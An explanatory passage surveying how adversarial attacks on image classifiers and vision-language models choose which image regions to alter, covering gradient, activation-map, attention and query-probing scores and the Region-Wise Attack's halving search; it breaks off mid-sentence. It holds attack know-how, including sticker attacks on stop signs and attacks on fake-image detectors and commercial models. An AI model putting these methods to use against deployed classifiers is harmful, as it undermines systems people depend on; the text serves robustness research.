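# Choosing which parts of an image to alter: top-down and bottom-up region selection in attacks on image classifiers

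## Attacking only part of an image

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a numerical score for every label it can assign. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. An adversarial attack changes the image so that a wrong label scores highest. The change is called the perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as an input that resembles the original but alters the model's prediction.

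Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a stop sign the scores 0.80 for "stop", 0.15 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "yield". The margin is the score of the right label minus the highest score among the wrong ones, here 0.65. If a perturbation changes the scores to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the margin falls to −0.05 and the attack has succeeded. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches for perturbations that lower the margin. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the margin falls below zero before the attack runs out of queries, where a query is one submission of an image to the classifier.

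Many attacks nudge every pixel a little. An attack on part of an image leaves most pixels alone and often changes the rest a lot, so the attacker has to decide where to make changes as well as what changes to make. A simple formula separates the two decisions:

`x' = x + m * d`

Here x is the original picture, x' is the altered one, and d is an array holding a proposed change for every pixel. The mask m is an array of zeros and ones that is multiplied by d entry by entry. For example, if four grey pixels have values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the proposed changes are +0.3, +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1, and the mask is 0, 1, 1, 0, then the result is 0.2, 0.9, 0.0, 0.9, because the mask cancels the first and last changes. The pixels that change are called the support of the perturbation.

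*Sparse-PGD* (2024) writes its perturbations as an array of magnitudes (d) times a mask (m). Opaque patches fit this formula too. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin coloured rectangles over a picture, which amounts to setting d to the paint colour minus the original colour. *SAIF* (2022) keeps m and d separate so that the attacker can limit the number of changed pixels independently of the size of each change, and because the mask on its own shows which pixels are vulnerable. The two choices still depend on each other, since the best place for a black patch may be a poor place for a white one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) therefore treats such attacks as a single search over which pixels to change and what values to give them.

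### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the classifier's parameters and compute gradients, which measure how fast the scores change as each pixel value changes. One gradient computation gives a rough guide to the effect of changing every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output. The attack is score-based if the classifier returns scores and decision-based if it returns only the predicted label. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) add an intermediate case, where the service returns scores for only its top few labels. Many commercial services work this way, but the survey found only one attack designed for this case.

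Choosing regions is much easier when the attacker can see the classifier's scores. The attacker can then black out one block of the picture, see the score of the right label fall from 0.80 to 0.77, and compare that drop with the next block's. An attacker who sees only labels gets "stop" from both trials and learns almost nothing about which block is better. This is one reason some decision-based attacks begin with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes an older attack of this type, Pointwise, which then restores original pixels for as long as the label stays wrong.

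An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. Targeted attacks are usually much harder. With about 1% of the picture covered and 10,000 queries allowed, Gupta and colleagues succeeded on 92.8% of images in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image network, and on 31.8% in targeted ones. (They used shorter strokes for the targeted attacks, so the goal may not explain the whole gap.)

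### Limits and measures

Papers often limit these attacks by either the number of pixels or values changed or the share of the picture's area altered. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) defines the L0 distance as the number of coordinates in which two images differ. The unit matters for colour pictures because each pixel holds three values, so a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels but 150,528 values. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts pixels. Gupta and colleagues use a share of the area, the number of ones in the mask divided by the number of pixels, so 1% of a 224 by 224 picture is about 500 pixels. Their attack stops adding strokes when the average over a batch of pictures reaches the limit, so a single picture can exceed it.

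The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) lets every pixel change by up to 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. An L0 limit without an L-infinity limit lets only a few pixels change, but each can take any colour. *SAIF* imposes both limits. Neither distance depends on how the changed pixels are arranged, so five hundred pixels in one square and five hundred scattered pixels have the same L0 distance from the original.

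The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. Papers differ in which images they count. Gupta and colleagues choose their test images to avoid counting the classifier's existing errors as successes. Oe and colleagues take a random sample and divide the number of images misclassified after the attack by the total. This includes images the classifier got wrong before the attack, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

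Gupta and colleagues count every failed attack at the full query limit, so their average query counts depend on the success rate as well as on speed. When few attacks succeed, the average mostly reflects the limit. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at 2% area, with a limit of 10,000 queries, they report 98.4% success and an average of 796 queries. Failures contribute 160 of those 796, and successful attacks averaged about 650. For the targeted attacks at 1% area, they report an average of 8,183 queries. Failures contribute 6,820 of those, and successful attacks averaged about 4,300.

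### Why alter only a part

One motive for altering only part of an image is to avoid notice, but a strong change confined to a corner can be easier to spot than a faint one spread over the whole image. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) observes that patches on real objects tend to be conspicuous. It also notes that an attacker can use a smaller patch if its location is well chosen.

Attackers have less choice of region when the target is a physical object. They can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot control the background, which also changes as the car approaches. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used a mask to confine the perturbation to the surface of the sign, and shaped it to look like graffiti. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier they had built give their chosen wrong label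 in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers also noticed that the position of the mask affected how well the attack worked. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that plain stickers at one fixed location can mislead classifiers on many signs, though the stickers were applied virtually, to street-level photographs.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to cars on sale. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published methods for hiding signs on four commercial car models. Only two of the 30 combinations of sign, method, source model and car worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. This seems to be partly because the cars remember a sign once they have detected it, so a hiding attack has to work at every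 moment until the car has passed. The results are evidence against the stickers being a practical threat, but much weaker evidence about whether one region of a picture matters more to a classifier than another, which attackers can measure directly on the classifier.

The remaining motive is to make the search smaller. A mask leaves fewer values to tune, which can reduce the number of queries, and queries can cost money, run into rate limits and attract attention. *Guessing Smart* (2018) makes this argument for concentrating changes in selected regions, provided the attacker guesses the regions correctly. Any perturbation that fits inside a small mask also fits inside a larger one around it, so shrinking the mask cannot create new adversarial examples. It can only make existing ones easier to find, and a badly placed mask may contain none.

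### Why the choice is hard

Cut a 224 by 224 picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and there are 14 rows of 14, or 196 blocks. The number of ways to choose some of them grows very fast:

| Blocks chosen | Possible choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 196 |
| 2 | 19,110 |
| 3 | 1,235,780 |
| 4 | 59,626,385 |
| 5 | 2,289,653,184 |

Five blocks cover about 2.6% of the image. There are 2.29 billion ways to choose them, so even with a single fixed colour, trying them all on one image would take more than 26 days at a thousand queries per second.

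A cleverer method might avoid the enumeration, but finding the smallest set of pixels whose change flips the label is NP-hard, as *SparseFool* (2018) and Song and colleagues both point out. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of pixels, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies a simplified version of the problem, which is to decide whether flipping at most k of a network's yes-or-no inputs can change its output. For networks with several layers this is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. For a single-layer linear model it is easy, because each input makes a fixed contribution to the output, so one can sort the inputs by contribution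 and flip them from the top. Sorting no longer suffices in a deeper network, where the effect of changing one pixel can depend on which others have changed.

NP-hardness concerns finding the exact minimum in the worst case, while an attacker only needs some set of blocks within the limit that works on the image at hand. An attacker can pick five blocks one at a time, each time keeping the block that lowers the margin most, in 196 + 195 + 194 + 193 + 192 = 970 queries. These may not be the best five blocks, and the attack may fail, but making 970 queries is feasible.

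*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much it helps an attacker to keep improvements. In its example, an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and the attacker may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of those to be helpful. Choosing a new set at every step, with no information about which pixels help, succeeds on at most about one step in 70 million. If the attacker instead swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only when it improves the margin, about 300 steps are enough on average. The calculation assumes that the effects of helpful pixels simply add up, which is a favorable case.

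### Top-down and bottom-up

Step-by-step searches can work top-down or bottom-up. Top-down selection starts from a large area, often the whole picture, and divides it, shrinks it or restores parts of it until the rest meets the limit. Bottom-up selection starts from pixels or small blocks and enlarges them or joins others to them. *Region-Wise Attack* (Luo and Xu, 2019) uses the two terms together, but both approaches are older. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) contrasts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which starts with no changeable pixels and adds them, with its own L0 attack, which starts with every pixel changeable and removes those that matter little.

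A small example shows how the direction affects the outcome. A picture is cut into 16 blocks, and an attacker may black out four of them. The invented numbers below give the drop in the margin, in hundredths, from blacking out each block. In this example, the drops add up.

```
6 5 1 0
5 7 0 1
1 0 0 2
0 1 1 9
```

A top-down search might black out each quarter of the picture in turn. The drops are 23 for the top left, 2 for the top right, 2 for the bottom left and 12 for the bottom right. It keeps the top left and has its four blocks after four queries:

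```
1 1 1 1      1 1 0 0
1 1 1 1  ->  1 1 0 0
1 1 1 1      0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1      0 0 0 0
```

A bottom-up search tests all 16 blocks singly and keeps the 9 in the corner. It then tests the other 15 with that block already black, keeps the 7, and goes on to add the 6 and one of the 5s:

```
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0      1 1 0 0
0 0 0 0  ->  0 1 0 0  ->  0 1 0 0  ->  0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
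0 0 0 1      0 0 0 1      0 0 0 1      0 0 0 1
```

The bottom-up search achieves a total drop of 27, compared with 23 for the top-down search, but it takes 58 queries instead of four and the altered area is in two pieces. The details of the search rule matter as much as its direction. If the bottom-up search could add only blocks that touch those already chosen, it would have stayed near its corner and finished with a drop of 13. With a limit of one block, the top-down search would have picked the block with a drop of 7, because it had already discarded the quarter containing the block with a drop of 9. When drops do not add up, two blocks that have no effect individually may have a large effect together. A bottom-up search that tests single blocks will miss such a pair, while a top-down search can find it if both blocks fall in the same part.

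In this literature, "region" can mean either the area that differs from the original at the end or the area that an attack updates in one step while it perturbs the whole picture. Oe and colleagues call the latter the "Update Area". Their attack first adds the full allowed change to every value in the picture, then flips the sign of that change inside one superpixel (a connected patch of similar colour) at a time. The L-infinity version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack starts from stripes across the whole picture and revises one small square per step. Both attacks search over regions, as do other whole-image searches over signs, but the finished picture differs from the original nearly everywhere, so their success rates are not evidence of what an attacker can do by changing only 2% of the pixels.

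## How attackers score and rank regions

An attacker who cannot try every set of regions usually starts by scoring each region with a guess at how much altering it would help the attack. Some scores come from the classifier's parameters or its outputs on queries. Others come from a separate program that doesn't use the classifier.

### Gradients

The cheapest score in a white-box attack uses the gradient of the loss, since one gradient computation covers every pixel. The loss is a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, such as the negative of the margin. Its gradient has one entry, g(i), for each pixel value i. To score a region R, the attacker adds up the sizes of the gradients inside it:

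`s(R) = sum of |g(i)| over all values i in R`

An attacker who has no access to the target's gradients can instead use those of a surrogate, another classifier that the attacker controls. *GreedyPixel* (2025) sorts pixels by the size of the surrogate's gradient, which requires no queries to the target, and then works through them in that order. The paper argues that this order beats a random one as long as the two classifiers' gradients are positively aligned, but the attacker cannot check the alignment in advance.

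A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but attacks that alter only a few pixels make large changes to them. If the slope at a pixel is 0.2, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.1 from brightening it by 0.5, but the slope may flatten or reverse long before that. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how far attackers can trust gradients for such large changes. The most reliable part was the sign, which tells the attacker whether to brighten or darken a pixel. The paper recommends following the gradient's ranking of candidate pixels only loosely, though its ranking of pixels to drop from a set already chosen was often better. How the classifier was trained also matters. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes gradient maps as noisy for ordinary classifiers and concentrated on few pixels for classifiers trained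 on adversarial examples, although gradients from the adversarially trained classifiers can mislead an attacker in other ways.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), uses the gradient of every label's output instead of a single loss. It is a targeted attack. For each pixel value i, let T be the rate at which the target label's output rises as the value increases, and let O be the sum of the same rates over all the other labels. The score is

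`S(i) = T × |O|  if T > 0 and O < 0;  otherwise S(i) = 0`

A value with T = 0.3 and O = −0.2 scores 0.06. A value with T = 0.5 and O = +0.1 scores 0, because brightening it would also help the competing labels. The same rule with the signs reversed scores pixels to darken.

The rule's second factor adds information only when the outputs are logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if the rule uses them, O always equals −T and the score is just T squared. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, the original attack used logits and a later version used probabilities.

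JSMA's first tests were on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The attack picks two pixels at a time, changes both by a fixed amount, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the classifier outputs the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. *Adversarial Examples* gives its success rate as 97%, with an average of 4.02% of the input changed, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. The number of possible pairs grows from 306,936 for a digit to 11.3 billion for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture. Because of this growth, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, left JSMA out of their tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. But Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, reported a 90% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet, with 447 values changed.

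The gradient at the picture itself can also be zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. Suppose the score for "stop" climbs from 0 to 1 as a pixel's value goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat up to the pixel's actual value of 1. The gradient there is zero, yet blacking out the pixel would wipe out the whole score. The method of integrated gradients avoids this by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline picture b, often plain black, to the picture x:

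`IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × average of g(i) along the path from b to x`

Here g is the gradient of the correct label's score. In the example, the average slope is 1 and the pixel differs from the baseline by 1, so the pixel scores 1. An attacker who samples 50 points on the path must compute 50 gradients instead of one. The baseline also introduces an error. If it is black, a pixel that is already black scores zero, no matter how much brightening it would help the attack.

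### Activation maps and attention

Convolutional networks pass a picture through layers of filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. A class activation map adds the grids together, weighting each by its importance to one label. In a widely used version called Grad-CAM, the weight w of a grid is the average gradient of the label's logit over that grid. The score at position p is

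`M(p) = max(0, w1 × A1(p) + w2 × A2(p) + ...)`

where A1(p) is the value of the first grid at p. With two grids and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position with values 4 and 3 scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A position with values 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, which the rule replaces with 0. The attacker then enlarges the map to the size of the picture.

Enlarging the map adds no detail. ResNet-50's last grid is 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 image, so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, and the map gives little information about which of the four 16 by 16 blocks inside a cell is best to alter. The map also shows which regions support the current label, and the best place to add evidence for a wrong label may be elsewhere.

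Qian and colleagues' attack perturbs only the pixels whose Grad-CAM score reaches a threshold, a set they call the contributing feature region. To check that these regions matter, they blacked out parts of 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures with ten labels. Blacking out everything outside the region lowered accuracy by no more than 3%, while blacking out the region lowered it by at least 60%. They describe the regions as smaller than their surroundings, but in their main CIFAR-10 results the attack changes 2,333 of the 3,072 values in a picture, or 76%. If the regions in the blackout test were that large, it is a weak test of Grad-CAM's scores, since blacking out three quarters of a picture would lower almost any classifier's accuracy.

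Computing an activation map requires access to a network's internals. In *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 without this access by computing the map on a smaller network, SqueezeNet. They allowed changes wherever the map was above zero. They report that the choice of small network made little difference.

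Vision-language models, which take a picture and text and reply in text, offer a similar signal. These models divide the picture into patches and, while producing each word, give every patch an attention weight:

`a(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum of exp(z(k)) over all patches k`

The number z(i) measures how well patch i matches the model's current attention query. A region's score is the average attention weight of its patches. SAGA, the attack in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026), takes these weights from one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and uses them to attack others, including closed commercial models.

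The SAGA paper first tests whether attention predicts sensitivity. For each of 50 pairs of a picture and a target text, it takes one small gradient step inside each of 20 random regions and records the change in loss. Regions with more attention tended to produce larger changes in most layers of the three models examined. SAGA uses the layer with the strongest correlation. Because that layer was chosen from many using the same 1,000 measurements, the correlation would probably be somewhat weaker on new pictures.

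### Detectors that never consult the target

An attacker can also score regions without any classifier. A salient-object detector is a program trained to mark the part of a picture that stands out to people. It gives each pixel a number D(i) between 0 and 1, and the attacker averages these over a region:

`s(R) = average of D(i) over the pixels in R`

Using a detector to choose the region requires no queries to the target. The Saliency Attack, for example, searches only inside the area that its detector marks. Other attackers use detectors that draw boxes around objects, though Qian and colleagues point out that the boxed areas are much larger than the regions whose features contribute to the classification.

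D's weakness is that it depends only on the picture. A photo of a stop sign gets the same map whichever classifier is under attack, and whether the attacker wants the label "yield" or "pizza". But classifiers do not all rely on the same parts of a picture. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of pixels that are enough to keep a network's output nearly unchanged, and found that different network designs often needed different areas of the same picture.

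The main object may not be the best region to alter. The LaVAN attack places a conspicuous patch away from it. When Qian and colleagues ran LaVAN on ImageNet with patches covering 3% of the picture, it succeeded on 95.1% of images. LaVAN can use any colours, however, so the object may still be the better place for fainter changes.

### Direct probing

An attacker who can see scores can simply alter one region and measure what happens:

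`s(R) = m(x) − m(x with R altered)`

Here m is the margin. Scoring 196 blocks takes 197 queries, one for each block and one for the unaltered picture. Unlike a gradient, each score measures the actual effect of a large change, but it holds only for the alteration the attacker tried. A black patch over a black tyre will score close to zero even if a white patch there would flip the label.

Probing can also cover many regions per query. A method called RISE hides random parts of the picture, repeats this many times, and scores each pixel by the classifier's average score over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. Another approach adds faint random noise to the whole picture and estimates the gradient from the results. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, use the formula

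`estimated g = (1 / (n × σ²)) × sum of f(x + z) × z over n noise patterns z`

where f is the classifier's score and σ is the strength of the noise. If f tends to be higher whenever the noise brightens a certain pixel, that pixel gets a positive estimate.

The estimates are poor unless the attacker makes a very large number of queries. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared them with true gradients by cosine similarity, which is 100% for two arrays pointing in the same direction and 0% for unrelated ones. The similarity was 11.4% with 10,000 noisy copies of a picture and 20.5% with 100,000. Adding noise to one random block at a time worked better, reaching 38.5% with blocks a tenth of the picture's size. They proved that blocks reduce the error if every pixel receives noise equally often under both methods, which requires about ten times as many queries for blocks of that size.

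When a target returns only labels, Zhang, Feng and colleagues replace the missing score with the distance between the predicted and true labels in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. A change from "cat" to "lynx" then counts for less than a change from "cat" to "bus", but the attacker still learns nothing from a probe that doesn't change the label.

### Ranking four blocks

Suppose a picture consists of four blocks, each a single grey value, and a classifier computes the margin for "bicycle" as

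`m = 0.6 × max(A, B) + 0.3 × C + 0.4 × D − 0.3`

Blocks A and B might hold the two wheels, either of which is enough for the classifier. The margin is 0.43 with the values in the table. The attacker may black out two blocks by setting them to zero.

| Block | Value | Gradient of the margin | Integrated gradient, black baseline | Drop when blacked out alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
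| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The plain gradient ranks A first and D second, but D is already almost black, so blacking it out barely lowers the margin. Blacking out A and D leaves a margin of 0.33. Integrated gradients and probing both rank A and C as the top two, and blacking out that pair leaves a margin of 0.22. All three attacks fail because the margin stays positive. Blacking out A and B is the only choice of two regions that would make the margin negative (−0.11), but every score ranks B last.

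B scores zero because the classifier does not need it while A is visible. Trędowicz and colleagues make the same point about real pictures, where the information in one pixel may also be present elsewhere. Scores can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* includes a tiny network trained to output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The network's gradient is small whenever either input is near 0, so when both start at 0, each looks unimportant, although raising both flips the output.

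A formula for the loss after a change d shows what single-region scores leave out:

`L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + sum of g(i) × d(i) + ½ × sum of H(i,j) × d(i) × d(j)`

The last sum runs over all pairs of values. H(i,j), an entry of the Hessian matrix, measures how changing value j alters the effect of changing value i. Scoring one region at a time leaves out the terms that link it to other regions. JSMA searches over pairs of pixels but also leaves these terms out, because it adds the two pixels' gradients. Zhang, Qian and colleagues calculate that storing every H(i,j) for a 256 by 256 colour picture would take 144 gigabytes. Their attack estimates these terms only among pixels it has already selected. Even the full Hessian would miss the interaction between the two wheels, because B has no effect until A has become darker than B.

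Recomputing scores after each step can help. Once A is black, B's gradient rises from 0 to 0.6, so an attack that recomputes gradients would pick A, then B, and succeed, but one that probes single blocks again after each step would pick C, then A, and fail. It could probe pairs, but on an image of 196 blocks that takes nearly a hundred times as many queries as probing single blocks. Shapley-value attributions, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions, capture some of these interactions but take more computation.

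### From a ranking to a region

The simplest way to turn a ranking into a region is to keep the top k entries, which fixes the region's size in advance. An attacker can instead keep every entry above a threshold, in which case the size varies from image to image.

The Key Region Attack starts with a high threshold and lowers it until the attack works. Liao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples for Fake Image Detection*, designed it against classifiers that label pictures as real or fake. It proceeds as follows:

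1. For each of several layers in the network, add up the gradients over the layer's feature maps, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the picture.
2. Make a mask for each layer that is 1 where the result exceeds the threshold, which starts at 0.8.
3. Multiply the masks together, so that a pixel stays in only if it exceeds the threshold in every layer.
4. Run an ordinary attack, apply the part of its perturbation that falls inside the mask, and test the picture.
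5. If the label has not changed, lower the threshold by 0.1, but never below 0.1, and repeat from step 2, keeping the changes made so far.

A pixel that scores 0.9 in a deep layer and 0.45 in a shallow one enters the region when the threshold drops to 0.4. Multiplying the masks therefore ranks each pixel by its lowest score across layers. Deep layers tend to mark large continuous areas, which the shallow layers cut down. The search is bottom-up because the region only grows, but the ranking fixes the order in which pixels are added before the attack makes its first change.

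Liao and colleagues report success rates of 99%. With projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, the changes covered between 0.1% and 1% of the picture. With DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change across the whole picture, they covered 21%. This is probably because DeepFool's original change is only just big enough to fool the classifier, and the mask removes most of it. Liao and colleagues did not compare their regions with random ones of the same size, so we can't tell from these results how much the ranking contributed.

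Some attacks use the scores as weights instead of applying a cut-off. *MS-GAGA* (2025) multiplies the step at each pixel, which is normally the same size everywhere, by the size of the gradient there. At the first step, the gradient's sign times its size is the gradient, so the attack begins with an ordinary gradient step. The weighting makes larger changes to sensitive pixels but leaves few pixels completely unchanged.

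### Does ranking help?

The clearest test comes from Zhang, Qian and colleagues' attack, LP-BFGS. It computes integrated gradients once, selects the k values with the highest scores, and then adjusts only those, using an optimisation method called BFGS that estimates curvature from successive gradients. The researchers also ran it on k random values and on the k values with the lowest scores. Zhang, Qian and colleagues report these success rates against ResNet-34 on ImageNet, in untargeted attacks:

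| Values altered | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.5% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 89.3% | 63.8% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 69.1% |

Changing 1,000 single colour values alters about 0.5% of a 256 by 256 picture. With 40 values changed, top-ranked choices succeeded 2.7 times as often as random ones. The gap in success rates was widest at 400 values, where it reached 25.5 percentage points, and had shrunk to 2.9 points by 1,000 values.

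The gap shrinks partly because success cannot exceed 100%. In the same experiment, the fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack that changes each value in a single step, still showed a gap of almost 20 points with 1,000 values. It succeeded on 59.0% of images with top-ranked values and 39.3% with random ones. A good ranking can also reduce the size of the changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to keep changes small, succeeded about equally often with 1,000 top-ranked and 1,000 random values (96.2% and 93.2%), but the perturbation was about twice as large with the random values, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes.

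The bottom-ranked results may make low-scoring pixels look less useful than they are. When the single-step attack targeted the 40 bottom-ranked values, only about 33 changed on average, compared with almost all 40 of the top-ranked ones. The unchanged values were probably already at the end of the brightness scale, and the step pushed them further out. A black baseline would give black pixels a score of zero, which would put many of them in the bottom group.

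Other comparisons with random regions support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *DDSA* (2026) reports that pixels chosen by an explanation method raised the loss more than random pixels did at every area tested, from the whole picture down to 40% of it. At 40%, one attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. However, a higher loss does not always mean more successes, and 40% is a large area. Wang, Yin and colleagues compared their search with and without the activation map on a single picture. Using the map led to visibly less noise, but one picture cannot support a general claim.

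The gains in SAGA were much smaller. SAGA makes targeted attacks on vision-language models and counts a success when another language model judges the resulting caption similar enough to the attacker's text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 49% of the time with high-attention regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with low-attention regions. On Qwen3.8 27B, the figures were 47%, 45% and 43%. If each figure comes from the 1,000 images in the study's main test and the runs are independent, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A two-point gain could easily be due to chance, although the same order on both models is some evidence of a real effect.

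SAGA's design limits how much region choice can matter. Each value may change by up to 16/255, and the attack runs in ten stages, drawing on the top 10% of patches, then the top 20%, and so on until it covers the whole image. By the later stages, high-attention and random regions probably overlap heavily. LP-BFGS can alter only the values it chose, so a bad choice weakens it much more. SAGA's ranking also comes from a different model than the one under attack, while LP-BFGS uses the target's own gradients.

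The order in which SAGA visited its regions made more difference than the choice of regions. Kwak and colleagues kept the regions and the total number of steps fixed and varied only the order. Across four target models, average success was 49% when the attack started with the small high-attention regions and moved outwards, 41% in random order and 40% in reverse order. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the outward order reached 63% and the alternatives between 46% and 51%, while on Gemini 2.5 Flash the order hardly mattered. Recomputing the attention map at every stage raised average success across nine models only from 47% to 48%, and took 324 seconds per picture instead of 81.

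## Shrinking a large region or growing a small one: the Region-Wise Attack

An attacker can also find a region by trial, without ranking the pixels first. Luo and Xu's Region-Wise Attack paints part of the image one solid colour, so it only has to search for a shape, a location and a colour. The attack is score-based, and it runs top-down when any wrong label will do and bottom-up when the attacker wants a particular one. Luo and Xu designed it for physical objects, where subtle pixel-by-pixel changes are hard to use because the camera's distance and angle keep changing.

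### The top-down search

For an untargeted attack, the search goes as follows:

1. Choose a colour c and take the whole picture as the current region.
2. Form four candidates, which are the left, right, top and bottom halves of the current region.
3. For each candidate, paint it in colour c, leave the rest of the picture as it was, and query the classifier.
4. Keep the candidate that gives the true label the lowest probability.
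5. Repeat from step 2 until the region is within the area limit.

If y is the true label and p(y) its probability, the rule in step 4 is

`keep the H in {left, right, top, bottom} with the lowest p(y | x with H painted c)`

The attack restores the original pixels in the parts of the region it does not select. The attacker can repeat the whole search with another colour.

This version is called continuous because the region stays in one piece. The discontinuous version adds two candidates to each round. One joins the top-left quarter of the region to the bottom-right quarter, and the other joins the remaining two quarters. These diagonal pairs also cover half the region, so the area shrinks just as fast. However, the final region can be in several pieces, and each round takes six queries instead of four.

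### The bottom-up search

For a targeted attack, the search starts with small squares of n by n pixels. It paints one square at a time, moving across the picture, and records the probability of the target label t for each position. It keeps the k best squares:

`keep the k squares Q with the highest p(t | x with Q painted c)`

It then tries doubling each of these squares left, right, up and down, and keeps the direction that gives the target the highest probability. A 2 by 2 square becomes a 2 by 4 rectangle, then perhaps a 4 by 4 square, and so on up to the limit.

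Keeping k squares partly protects the search against a bad start, but the protection may be weak because the best squares in a scan are often neighbours that cover much the same area.

### Why the goal decides the direction

An untargeted attack only has to remove evidence for the true label. If painting over the left half of a picture makes "stop" much less likely, some of the evidence for "stop" was probably in that half, and the next round can test smaller parts of it.

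A targeted attack has to make the classifier choose one particular label. Painting half a picture blue is unlikely to make it look much like a "yield" sign, whichever half is painted. The classifier would then give "yield" a probability close to zero for all four candidates, and the first choice, which the search cannot undo, would be close to arbitrary. A small square leaves nearly all the original picture in place, so the search can look for spots where a bit of colour pushes the classifier towards "yield". The differences in probability between spots may still be tiny, which is a problem if the service rounds its scores.

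Solid-coloured patches generally work poorly in targeted attacks. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which placements work, to position solid rectangles on ImageNet pictures. In untargeted attacks on four ordinary networks, the rectangles reduced accuracy to zero while covering 4% to 6% of the picture. In targeted attacks, with up to 50,000 queries per picture, they produced the target label only 25% to 28% of the time and covered 14% to 19% of the picture. Patches with textures typical of the target label succeeded at least 97% of the time while covering under 8%. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a solid patch removes information without adding any.

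That explanation is probably too strong, because the arrangement of the patches can carry information too. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025), the attacker shines an infrared lamp at a traffic sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the lamp, so those parts of the sign keep their normal colour while the camera records a colour shift everywhere else. The attacker has little control over colour and mostly chooses which cells of a 32 by 32 grid to block. The attack still produces wrong labels that the attacker chose, and its success rate reached 100% in the best physical tests.

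The number of labels probably matters as well. A targeted attack must make the classifier choose one particular wrong label, out of nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues' low figures therefore don't cast doubt on whether solid regions can work in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but they are a reason not to expect the same success on ImageNet.

### What halving costs

Each round of the top-down search halves the area, so six rounds leave 1/64 of the picture, or just under 1.6%. If the limit is 1.6% of the pixels, the search therefore takes 6 × 4 = 24 queries per colour in the continuous version and 6 × 6 = 36 in the discontinuous one, regardless of the picture's size.

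The obvious alternative is to slide a square window over the picture and test every position. For a picture N pixels wide and a window s pixels wide, that takes (N − s + 1)² queries:

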